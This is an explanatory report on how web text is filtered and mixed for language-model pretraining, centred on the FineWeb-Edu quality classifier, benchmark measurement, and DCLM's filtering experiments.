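# Mathematics, code and reasoning text in language-model pretraining, and the benchmark gains from quality filtering

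## How pretraining data is chosen and how a gain is measured

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting each next token in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and developers measure both text and the length of training in tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a passage but has not yet been trained to answer requests. That training comes later, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example questions with good answers and through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards answers verified as correct.

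Developers choose the pretraining mix, meaning which sources go into the pretraining text and what share of the tokens each one supplies. Many developers report that their base models score higher on standard tests when they filter the web pages in the mix for quality or add mathematics, computer code and worked solutions. The better text may well be the reason, but a new model often also differs from the old one in size, design and length of training, and some tests closely match the kind of text its developers added.

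### From web page to training text

Most open pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots taken since 2007. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, puts its current size at about 10 petabytes. The largest companies seem to have switched to their own crawlers, but open models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron still get the vast majority of their pretraining text from Common Crawl.

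Raw web pages are full of menus, adverts and spam, and many are copies of other pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into training text. The team tested most of the steps by training small models on the output. The first step is extraction, which pulls the readable text out of a page's code. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version, but it keeps a lot of menu text, so the team ran trafilatura, an existing open-source extraction tool, on the original pages, which produced better models.

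The team then used simple rules to drop sites on an adult-content blocklist, keep pages that a language classifier scored at 0.65 or more for English, and remove pages with too much repetition. That left about 36 trillion tokens.

To remove duplicate pages, the team cut each page into overlapping five-word sequences and computed 112 short fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of 8. Two pages count as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints match in at least one group. If two pages share a fraction *s* of their sequences, the chance that they count as duplicates is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or about 77 per cent when *s* is 0.75 and about 5 per cent when *s* is 0.5.

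Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately gave better models than removing them across all the snapshots at once. When the team deduplicated across all the snapshots, working back from the newest, only 4 trillion tokens survived and test scores barely moved. In a snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the nine-tenths removed, with more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords, presumably because good pages stay online and are crawled repeatedly. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens. Further rules, such as dropping pages where 12 per cent or fewer of the lines end in punctuation, reduced the 20 trillion tokens to 15 trillion.

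A quality classifier then scores every remaining page, and the developer keeps those that score above a threshold. To make FineWeb-Edu, the strictest version of the data, the team used a classifier that rates educational value. They kept 1.3 trillion tokens, less than 4 per cent of the 36 trillion that had passed the first rules.

In the last step, mixing, the developer combines filtered web text with other sources, such as code repositories, and sets the share of each. The shares matter because some kinds of text are rare on the web. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) reports that mathematics makes up less than 0.5 per cent of Common Crawl.

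### The tests

Six tests, or benchmarks, recur in work on pretraining data.

| Test | Task | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | School, university and professional knowledge in 57 subjects; four options | 25 per cent |
| ARC | Grade-school science questions; nearly always four options | about 25 per cent |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the sensible continuation of a passage; four options | 25 per cent |
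| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems; the model writes a solution | near zero |
| MATH | Competition mathematics; the model writes a solution | near zero |
| HumanEval | Short Python programming tasks; the tester runs the code | near zero |

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected the 15,908 questions of MMLU from practice exams and similar sources. One high-school mathematics question is "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?", with the options 75, 76 (correct), 22 and 23. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5 per cent on the whole test, and the paper estimates that experts would score 89.8 per cent. The three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, with up to 13 billion parameters, scored about 25 per cent, which is what guessing gives. The largest, with 175 billion, scored 43.9 per cent.

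GSM8K, introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), has about 8,500 problems, of which 1,000 are for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution is 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 / 16 = 6 cookies each. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give the final number without writing out the steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6 to 5.2 per cent.

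A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so testers usually put a few solved examples before the question and let the model continue the pattern. This is called few-shot prompting. Testers usually give five examples for MMLU, eight for GSM8K and four for MATH.

The form of a multiple-choice question has a large effect on a model's score. In the lettered form, the prompt lists all the options, labelled A to D, and the tester checks which letter the model rates most probable. In the completion form, the prompt does not list the options. The tester puts each answer in turn after the question and compares the probabilities the model assigns them, usually with a correction for length, since longer answers tend to be less probable. For example, when asked what the Earth's core mainly consists of, with basalt, iron, magma and quartz as the options, a small model may rate "iron"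 the most probable continuation but still fail to connect it with the letter B.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, tracked a 7-billion-parameter model through its training. In the lettered form it stayed at chance on MMLU until it had seen about 400 billion tokens, while the completion form gave a useful signal from early on. Strong models score higher in the lettered form. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 93.7 per cent on the harder part of ARC in the lettered form and 69.0 in the completion form. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend scoring a model both ways and keeping the better result, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) does so. Many published scores follow other conventions. For Llama 3 8B on the same ARC test, Meta reported 78.6 per cent and a public leaderboard reported 60.2, both with 25 examples in the prompt.

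The best models now score so close to the maximum on these tests that there is little room left to measure improvement. The top MMLU score rose from 43.9 for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 91.8 for o1 at the end of 2024, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), and the research group Epoch AI gives 93 for OpenAI's later o3. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found wrong answer keys throughout popular benchmarks, so scores can hardly rise much further. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without MMLU scores, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). On GSM8K, Wikiel's *GSM8K reports 99.0 for all three models* (2026) lists 99.0 per cent for o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MATH 500, a set of 500 MATH problems, the top three models scored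 96.4, 96.2 and 96.0 per cent when Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) stopped adding new models.

Large base models also score near the top of GSM8K, before any fine-tuning. The 30-billion-parameter model in *No Second Run* (2026) gets 92.80 per cent. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated, naively by their own account, that a fine-tuned model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, some 300,000 times as many, to reach 80 per cent. The two base models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), with 120 billion and 30 billion parameters, both score 91.74. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues call a benchmark saturated once it can no longer reliably separate the top models, and they found saturation in nearly half of the 60 they examined. Scores still vary widely among small base models. In a table in *Olmo 3* (2025), twelve models with 7 to 9 billion parameters score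 between 30.0 and 84.5 on GSM8K. Controlled experiments on pretraining data often use even smaller models. Those in the FineWeb experiments had 1.71 billion parameters, and Essential AI's had 2.3 billion.

### Points, per cent and noise

A gain can look small or large depending on the unit. In the FineWeb experiments, switching to FineWeb-Edu raised a small model's MMLU score from 33 to 37 per cent, a gain of 4 points, or about 12 per cent in relative terms. Since guessing gives 25 per cent, the model's margin over guessing rose by half, from 8 points to 12. The same number of points also means more near the top of the scale. Going from 90 to 95 per cent halves the errors, and Epoch AI cautions about its own charts that this is arguably harder than going from 50 to 55.

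Small gains can be noise. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 40 per cent has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000), about 1.5 points. Two such models would need to differ by roughly 4 points, or somewhat less because both answer the same questions, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Scores also vary with the prompt, by 4 to 5 per cent on MMLU according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so a comparison means little unless both models are tested with the same set-up.

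### Loss

During training, developers watch the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text (lower is better). At each position, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

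Loss and test accuracy can disagree, partly because loss depends on the text used to measure it. Penedo and colleagues found that their model trained on plain FineWeb had lower perplexity on broad web sources, Reddit and 4chan, whereas the FineWeb-Edu model tended to do better on Wikipedia, academic papers and code. The FineWeb-Edu model scored clearly higher on MMLU and ARC, despite its higher loss on ordinary web pages.

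A model can also have higher accuracy but a worse loss than another because accuracy only requires the right option to be the most probable, by however little, while loss depends on the probability it receives. Suppose model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.2 on the rest, where it prefers a wrong option. Its accuracy is 50 per cent and its average loss on the answers is 0.86. Model B always gives the right answer 0.4 and each of the three wrong ones 0.2, so its accuracy is 100 per cent but its loss is worse, at 0.92. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model for up to 100 epochs (full passes over the training problems), its loss on the test problems soon started to get worse while its accuracy kept rising, because the model was becoming overconfident.

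### Compute

More training usually raises scores whatever the text, so a fair comparison has to keep track of compute, which developers measure in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. A standard approximation is

FLOPs = 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each parameter and token, a model does one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so the count includes only those.

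The formula can also express a gain from better data as a reduction in compute. The 1.71-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6 per cent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, or about 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The same model needed 300 billion tokens of Matrix, the next best open dataset on that test, and so about eight times the compute, to reach a similar score.

### Three experimental designs

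A fixed-budget comparison keeps the number of training tokens the same and changes only their source. In the FineWeb experiments, every model had the same 1.71-billion-parameter design, and all models within an experiment trained on the same number of tokens, either 28 billion or 350 billion. The team trained two models on each version of the data, with different random samples and different starting values, and averaged their scores. Any difference in scores larger than the noise is then due to the data, at least for models of that size and on those tests. The weakness is that the models were small. The team trained more than 70 of them, using an estimated 80,000 GPU hours, and training that many larger models would not have been feasible.

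When the total number of training tokens is fixed, adding mathematics means removing other text, and the experiment measures the effect of both changes. Suppose a developer trains on 1 trillion tokens and gives 20 per cent of them to mathematics. The mathematics replaces 200 billion tokens of other text. If that text was junk, part of any gain on GSM8K comes from removing it. If it was history and law, the MMLU score may fall as the GSM8K score rises. The developer could instead keep everything and add the mathematics on top, but the run would then have 1.2 trillion tokens and use 20 per cent more compute, so the extra training could also explain the gain. Good mathematical text is also limited. FineMath 3+, one of the best open collections of mathematical web pages, has 32 billion tokens, so filling 200 billion from it would mean showing the model every page about six times.

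Continued pretraining takes an existing base model and trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of text. Developers call it mid-training when they do it before fine-tuning. Essential AI trained a 2.3-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens of general web text, then trained separate copies for another 80 billion tokens, each on a different mathematical data set, after removing text that overlapped with the test questions. A control model trained on 80 billion more tokens of the original web text. The control scored 4.8 per cent on GSM8K and the model trained on FineMath 3+ scored 26.4 per cent, a gain of 21.6 points. Measuring the gain against the control excludes any improvement that came only from training on a quarter more tokens.

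This design takes little compute, and it gives a signal on hard tests where a small model trained from scratch on 80 billion tokens would show almost none. However, it measures the effect of concentrated mathematics text at the very end of training, which is only weak evidence of how the same pages would affect a model if they were spread through the whole run. Adding so much mathematics late in training may also weaken abilities that a mathematics test does not measure.

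Comparisons of finished models are the most common kind and the weakest evidence about data. *Olmo 3* reports GSM8K scores of 75.5 per cent for Olmo 3 7B, 84.5 for Qwen3 8B and 56.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. These models differ in data, size, number of training tokens and recipe, and for many of them the developers have not published the pretraining text, which may include test questions. The pattern across tests can still hint at differences in data. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's base model beats GLM-4.5-Air by 5 points on MMLU and by 34 on MATH. Pretraining text richer in mathematics could explain this pattern, but a difference in design or training length could also have contributed.

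Some scores in such tables probably reflect grading errors rather than the model's ability. The *Olmo 3* table lists NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B at 82.3 per cent on GSM8K but 4.5 on MATH, and IBM's Granite 3.3 8B at 0.0 on HumanEval. A model that solves four in five of GSM8K's word problems should not fail nearly all of MATH's competition problems when weaker models solve at least a fifth of them. More likely, the grading program could not read the format of the model's answers.

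## FineWeb-Edu: keeping only educational web pages

FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated most useful for teaching schoolchildren. It contains 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9 per cent. Meta and Microsoft had already used similar classifiers to filter text for Llama 3 and Phi-3, but neither published its classifier or the filtered text. Hugging Face published its prompt, its classifier and the data in 2024, so other researchers could check the gains and see which pages the filter kept.

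### How the classifier works

A large language model first grades a sample of pages. A much smaller model then learns to predict those grades and grades the remaining pages.

Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, grade 460,000 random pages from one Common Crawl snapshot. The prompt asked how useful each page would be for teaching at primary and grade-school level, on a scale from 0 to 5, and told the model to build the grade one point at a time:

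- one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among adverts
- a second if the page deals with matters relevant to education, but in a superficial or disorganised way
- a third if it is coherent, suits classroom use and introduces key ideas from a school curriculum
- a fourth if it is like a textbook chapter or tutorial for grade school, in a clear and consistent style
- a fifth if it is outstanding teaching material, with detailed reasoning and nothing too complex.

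The model had to justify its grade in up to 100 words before giving the total. Adding up points worked better than asking for a single overall rating. The team aimed the prompt at school level so that the model would not favour highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts. The team says in *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's longer account on the web, that it also tried two Mixtral models and a jury of three models as graders, but found Llama 3 alone the most reliable.

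Grading all 15 trillion tokens this way would have cost far too much. The team therefore took a small embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists, and fitted a linear regression on top of it:

predicted grade = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Here the *x*s are the numbers that represent the page, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* to match Llama's grades as closely as possible. The embedding model stayed fixed. The team trained the regression on 410,000 of the graded pages and checked it on the other 50,000. They then ran it over all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 GPU hours. They rounded each prediction to a whole number and kept the pages at 3 or above, so a page with a raw score of 2.6 passes. One page that passed, with a score of 3.125, comes from the French embassy in the United States and describes France's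 58 nuclear reactors, according to Hugging Face's dataset page, *fineweb edu*.

Penedo and colleagues report an F1 score of 82 per cent for the classifier. F1 combines the share of the right pages that a classifier finds with the share of its picks that are right. Hugging Face's documentation, *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, includes a table of predicted against actual grades for about 47,000 pages. Llama gave 4,339 of these pages a grade of 3 or more, and the classifier found 2,679 of them, or 62 per cent. It also picked 834 pages that Llama had graded below 3, which is 24 per cent of its picks. F1 for the pages the filter keeps is therefore about 68 per cent. The 82 per cent seems to be an average of that figure and the 97 per cent for rejected pages, which are easy to get right because there are so many of them. Still, about nine in ten of the mistakes confuse a 2 with a 3, so few very poor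 pages get in.

### Test scores with and without the filter

The main experiment compared plain FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu, using the team's usual 1.71-billion-parameter models and 350 billion tokens. Besides the 4-point gain on MMLU, the score on ARC rose from 46 to 57 per cent, a gain of 11 points or 24 per cent. Penedo and colleagues also report a clear gain on OpenBookQA, a four-choice test of elementary science. (The paper that introduced it takes its title from a typical question, whether a suit of armour can conduct electricity.)

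The filter improved scores on tests of school science and academic knowledge, which roughly match the criteria in the grading prompt, but did little elsewhere. The average over the whole set of tests rose by only about 2 per cent, and Hugging Face notes a slight fall on HellaSwag, the passage-completion test.

The team also tried other thresholds in shorter runs. Keeping only pages above 3 raised scores further on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but it considerably lowered scores on HellaSwag and PIQA (a test of everyday physical knowledge, such as how to use household objects). It would also leave very little text. In the table of grades, only about 1 per cent of pages have a predicted grade of 4 or more, compared with about 7.5 per cent at 3 or more. One per cent of FineWeb is roughly 150 billion tokens, less than half of what the main experiment used. A threshold of 2 also did well and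 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, so Hugging Face released that version too.

The evaluation is mildly circular because the team chose the threshold of 3 for its balance of scores on the same tests they used to report the result. However, the threshold runs used pages from a single snapshot, and the gains on knowledge tests held up in the longer run on all 96 snapshots.

Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues at Google (2026) have since compared the FineWeb-Edu classifier with unfiltered text and with their own method, which needs no small imitation model. For *TBDFILTERING*, they trained models of Google's Gemma 3 design with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each. Their method embeds all the pages and groups them into a tree of clusters, with broad clusters at the top and narrow ones below. Starting at the top, it samples up to 100 passages from a cluster and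 has Gemini 2.5 Flash grade them. It keeps the whole cluster if the average grade is high, discards it if the average is low, and otherwise moves down to the smaller clusters inside it. They ran the method once with the FineWeb-Edu prompt and once with a general prompt that rewards clear language and any kind of information, including children's stories and informative product descriptions.

The table gives the percentage scores of the 4-billion-parameter models trained on pages from FineWeb. WinoGrande tests whether a model can choose which of two nouns fills a gap in a sentence.

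| Test | No filter | FineWeb-Edu classifier | Tree method, educational prompt | Tree method, general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 37.9 | 48.5 | 47.3 | 45.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 22.2 | 27.5 | 27.6 | 25.9 |
| MMLU | 25.4 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 25.7 |
| HellaSwag | 71.1 | 68.6 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| WinoGrande | 63.1 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| PIQA | 78.4 | 78.2 | 79.6 | 79.7 |

The ARC gain recurs at almost the same size, 10.6 points, and the loss on HellaSwag also recurs, at 2.5 points. The MMLU scores are too close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing to show whether the gain on that test recurs, and about half of the OpenBookQA gain only brings the model from below chance up to chance. The classifier's effect also depends on the source text. Its gain on ARC was 4.3 points on C4, an older filtered crawl, and there was none on The Pile, a mixture of books, papers, code and web pages. FineWeb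 gave the filter by far the most text to choose from, with 4.13 trillion tokens against 334 billion for The Pile and 173 billion for C4. Averaged over all three model sizes and all three sources, the classifier improved ARC by 11 per cent and changed every other test score by about 1 per cent or less.

The last two columns differ only in the prompt, since the grader and method are the same. Compared with no filter, the general prompt gains 7.6 points on ARC and 1.4 on HellaSwag, while the educational prompt gains 9.4 on ARC but loses 0.4 on HellaSwag. The two prompts differ by at most 2.2 points on any test, so the differences could partly be noise, but they are what one would expect if a narrow definition of "educational" removes text that teaches everyday common sense.

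### German, Romanian and other languages

In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) repeated the FineWeb-Edu recipe for ELMOD, a German model with 2.7 billion parameters designed to run on phones. A Mistral model graded 1.4 million pages using a German version of the prompt, and the team trained a regression model on the grades. They then trained test models on 20 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on German versions of ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU. A threshold of 1 made no difference compared with unfiltered text. A threshold of 2 raised the average score, and a threshold of 3 raised it no further, even though it cut the share of words kept on one crawl from 17 to 4 per cent. Filtering therefore helped in German too, but at a lower threshold than the English team chose. The average could hide a trade-off between ARC and HellaSwag like the one in English.

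In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) kept only 6.4 billion tokens of Romanian text at a filtering threshold of 3.5, too few to train a model from scratch. They instead continued pretraining Meta's Llama-2-7B, training one copy on filtered Romanian pages and another on the same number of unfiltered tokens. The copy trained on filtered pages scored higher on Romanian versions of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. They trained each copy only once, so small differences may be chance, and the experiment provides little evidence about filtering throughout pretraining.

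*Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) covers a wider range of languages and scripts. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on its filtered data matched the baseline's MMLU score with as little as 15 per cent of the training tokens. Hugging Face has also applied the FineWeb-Edu method to PDF files. It trained its *FinePDFs-Edu classifier (anp_Deva)*, for the eastern Indian language Angika, on 191,651 grades from Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-235B.

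### What the classifier selects

Penedo and colleagues clustered 50,000 pages each from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu by subject to see how the filter changes the mix of topics. FineWeb-Edu has a much larger share of pages on education and teaching and on history, culture and politics. It has a smaller share on business, finance and law, on film and entertainment, and on travel and property. In FineWeb, words for religions tend to appear with dating terms ("christian dating", "jewish singles"), whereas the typical word associations in FineWeb-Edu come from history and health, such as "man" with "king".

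The two models' perplexity follows the same pattern. The FineWeb-Edu model had lower (better) perplexity than the plain FineWeb model on research papers, 23.4 against 32.3, and on Wikipedia's mathematics articles, 9.9 against 12.7. Its perplexity was higher on general web text, 18.3 against 14.5, and on Wikipedia's entertainment articles, 19.0 against 13.7. On tweets in African American English it was more than double the plain model's, 575 against 247, and on tweets by white Americans it was nearly double. Even on Wikipedia, the usual example of good text, the two models were almost level overall, with 8.6 against 8.7 on one sample and 12.2 against 12.0 on another.

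The same prompt can also favour different subjects in different languages. Filtering increased the share of food and dining pages in Negoiță and colleagues' Romanian text but reduced it in English. The filtered Romanian set had noticeably less science, mathematics and technology than the English one. Hugging Face warns in its documentation that the classifier may overfit to text that merely looks academic, especially at the higher grades, and may do less well on university-level or specialised material.

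### Higher scores without better prediction

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, examined whether such filters find text that is better in general or text that resembles the tests. It used a simpler type of classifier that is not trained to imitate grades. The developer picks a reference collection of supposedly good documents, trains a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web text, and keeps the web pages that the classifier scores as most similar to the reference.

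The team used RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens, and several reference collections, including OpenOrca (3 million examples written with the help of GPT models), KnowledgePile (a million knowledge-rich documents) and the questions of ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC. They trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller top slices of the web text, though never so small that a model saw a page twice. Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter got stricter, but with a reference collection of mathematical web pages, the strictest filter lowered it, presumably because the text became too specialised.

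They then measured each model's loss on the reference collection itself. If the filter worked by finding text like the reference, this loss should keep falling as the filter tightens. Instead it fell at first and then rose again, for every collection except ARC-Easy. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text did. For a model that fitted its training text perfectly, the loss on the reference text would be

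loss = *H* + *D*,

where *H* is the unpredictability of the reference text, which stays the same, and *D* measures how much the training text differs from it. A rising loss therefore suggests that strict filtering moves the training text away from the reference collection.

The explanation lies in what the classifier computes. An ideal classifier of this type gives a page the score

*s* = *p*(reference) / (*p*(reference) + *p*(web)),

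where the two *p*s are how likely such a page is in the reference collection and on the web. The score depends only on the ratio of the two. Suppose science explainers make up 30 per cent of the reference collection and 10 per cent of the web, while solved exercises make up 10 per cent of the reference and 1 per cent of the web. The explainers score 0.75 and the exercises 0.91. A filter that keeps the top 1 per cent of the web keeps only exercises, even though explainers are three times as common in the reference collection. A model trained on the result is good at exercises and poor at explainers, so its average loss on the reference collection gets worse. If the test consists of exercises, its score goes up.

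Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern when they split KnowledgePile into ten parts by score. As the filter tightened, loss on the top tenth fell steadily and loss on the bottom tenth rose sharply. The top tenth was also closest to ARC-Easy in content. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth alone improved its ARC-Easy score, while fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the whole collection did not. They also tested a method that tries to match the make-up of the reference collection. With OpenOrca as the reference, it gave lower loss on OpenOrca but a lower test score than the classifier.

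They also argue that training on filtered text can beat training on the reference data itself. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20 per cent of the web text, treated that as a new and practically unlimited reference collection, and then used it to select the top 1 per cent of the web. The model trained on the top 1 per cent scored 53.8 per cent, against 50.1 for the one trained on the new reference collection. This result is weaker than it sounds because the new reference collection was itself lightly filtered web text, so the experiment mostly shows that a strict filter beat a loose one.

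In their last test, they define one set of text as better than another if a model trained on it predicts the *worse* set more accurately than a model trained on the worse set does. This can happen because training is imperfect and clean text is easier to learn from. When they made bad text by scrambling the word order in some documents, the definition mostly worked, and models trained on text with less scrambling also did better on text with more scrambling. Text sorted by the classifier showed no such pattern. They conclude that this kind of filtering is only "a way to better align with downstream evaluations", meaning the tests that developers run afterwards.

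It is less certain how far this applies to FineWeb-Edu, because its classifier imitates grades for stated criteria without using a reference collection, and because the Apple experiments used small models and mostly a single test. But Penedo and colleagues reported the same combination of much higher scores on school tests and worse prediction of most web text.

### Wikipedia style

The classifier might also be responding to how a page is written, regardless of what it says. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a large Qwen model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles. They told it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within 10 per cent of the original length. The mean FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and mean scores from two similar NVIDIA classifiers rose from about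 1.2 to about 1.6. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined.

A customer's review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it scored 0.52. Rewritten under the heading "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea", it scored 2.76, which the filter rounds to 3, enough to enter FineWeb-Edu. A teaching resource on binary code, which already scored 4.17, barely changed. Overall, about 6 or 7 per cent of the pages (the paper gives both figures) failed the filter in their original form and passed it after rewriting. The filter normally keeps fewer than one page in ten, so rewriting would increase the number of pages kept by more than half. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also warn that someone could use such rewriting to plant text in a model's training data.

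They traced part of the problem to Llama, the large model that supplied the original grades. Three students graded each of 100 pages using the same criteria, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. But the pair had picked pages where rewriting changed the score most, so the gap on ordinary pages may well be smaller.

A rewritten page may deserve its higher score, because the grading prompt rewards coherence and a clear style, and the page may be better to learn from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train models on the rewritten text, but the German team, Gold and colleagues, did something similar. They had a small Qwen model turn pages that had scored between 1.5 and 2 into textbook chapters or blog posts. A model trained only on these did as well as models trained on pages that had originally scored 2 or 3. The German prompts were much freer than the Wikipedia ones,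 and the one for blog posts told the model to make something up if the page had too little content. Some of the benefit could therefore come from knowledge that the Qwen model added. That explanation would be hard to apply to the tea review, where the rewriting changed the style but added no facts.

### In the filter's defence

The strongest evidence for the filter is that a different research team, using a different model design, also found the ARC gain with the number of training tokens held fixed, so more compute cannot explain it. The resemblance between the training text and the tests does not make the gain fake, because the grading prompt describes school material without mentioning any test, and a model that knows more school science is more useful to many people. But because of that resemblance, the 11-point gain on ARC is a poor guide to how much the model improved in general, and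 the average rose by only 2 per cent.

Many developers would accept worse prediction of ordinary web pages, since few users want a model that is good at predicting adverts. The doubled perplexity on tweets is more serious, because it suggests that the model has become worse at informal language and at a dialect that millions of people speak. Developers can partly compensate by mixing in other sources, and Penedo and colleagues recommend adding code and specialised collections.

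Despite their criticism, Nait Saada and colleagues also recommend filtering. They see its main value as removing bad text at scale, and they consider a small collection of excellent documents more useful for training a filter than a model, because such a collection lacks diversity. The German experiments fit this view. The model trained on text that simple rules had rejected performed worst, removing that text improved results considerably, and the classifier improved them further only up to a threshold of 2. This suggests that FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3 is stricter than many purposes require. It also leaves too little text for long training runs. Gold and colleagues trained their final 2.7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens, three times as many as FineWeb-Edu contains, and a developer training on that scale has to repeat pages or loosen the filter. Later filters such as DCLM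 and Nemotron-CC keep more of the web, and some newer experiments suggest that filtering helps less as compute grows.

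## DCLM, Nemotron-CC and Atlantic-CC: how strictly to filter

Developers of open web datasets have moved towards keeping more text, which long training runs need. DCLM, from 2024, has 3.8 trillion tokens. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, from the end of that year, has 6.3 trillion, and Atlantic-CC, from December 2026, has 17.1 trillion. All three draw on Common Crawl, and most of the difference in size comes from how each team decided which pages to keep.

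### A shared pool and a fixed recipe

Before 2024, researchers often tested new filters on models that also differed in other ways. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common benchmark to avoid this. It provides a pool of 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion documents that Common Crawl collected before 2023. Anyone can select training text from the pool, train a model on it with a prescribed recipe and run the model on 53 tests.

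The recipe has five scales, from a model with 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens to one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion. Li and colleagues trained models on ten versions of the data at several scales to check whether results at the smaller scales carry over to the larger ones. Scores at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 412 million and 0.98 with scores at 2.8 billion.

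Their main measure, CORE, averages 22 tests that give a steady signal even for small models. It rescales each one so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance).

An accuracy of 70 per cent on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25, becomes 60.

### Training the DCLM classifier

Li and colleagues compared seven ways of filtering for quality, using models with 1.4 billion parameters. Without a quality filter, the model scored 27.5 on CORE. Keeping the pages that other pages were most likely to link to lowered the score to 26.1. A classifier built on text embeddings, similar in design to FineWeb-Edu's, scored 27.2. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful gave 28.6. FastText, one of the simplest methods, gave the best result, 30.2.

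FastText assigns a list of numbers to every word and every pair of neighbouring words. It averages these lists over a page and turns a weighted sum of the averages into a probability that the page belongs with a set of positive examples. It ignores word order beyond the pairs and is fast enough to run over trillions of tokens. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples and half random web pages.

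The choice of positive examples mattered a great deal. Earlier developers had used sources such as Wikipedia and books. Li and colleagues instead combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, with popular posts from ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They varied the examples and the share of pages kept, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens each time.

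| Positive examples | Pages kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | top 10 per cent | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | top 15 per cent | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | top 20 per cent | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia | top 10 per cent | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (a web collection) | top 10 per cent | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | top 10 per cent | 37.5 | 24.4 |

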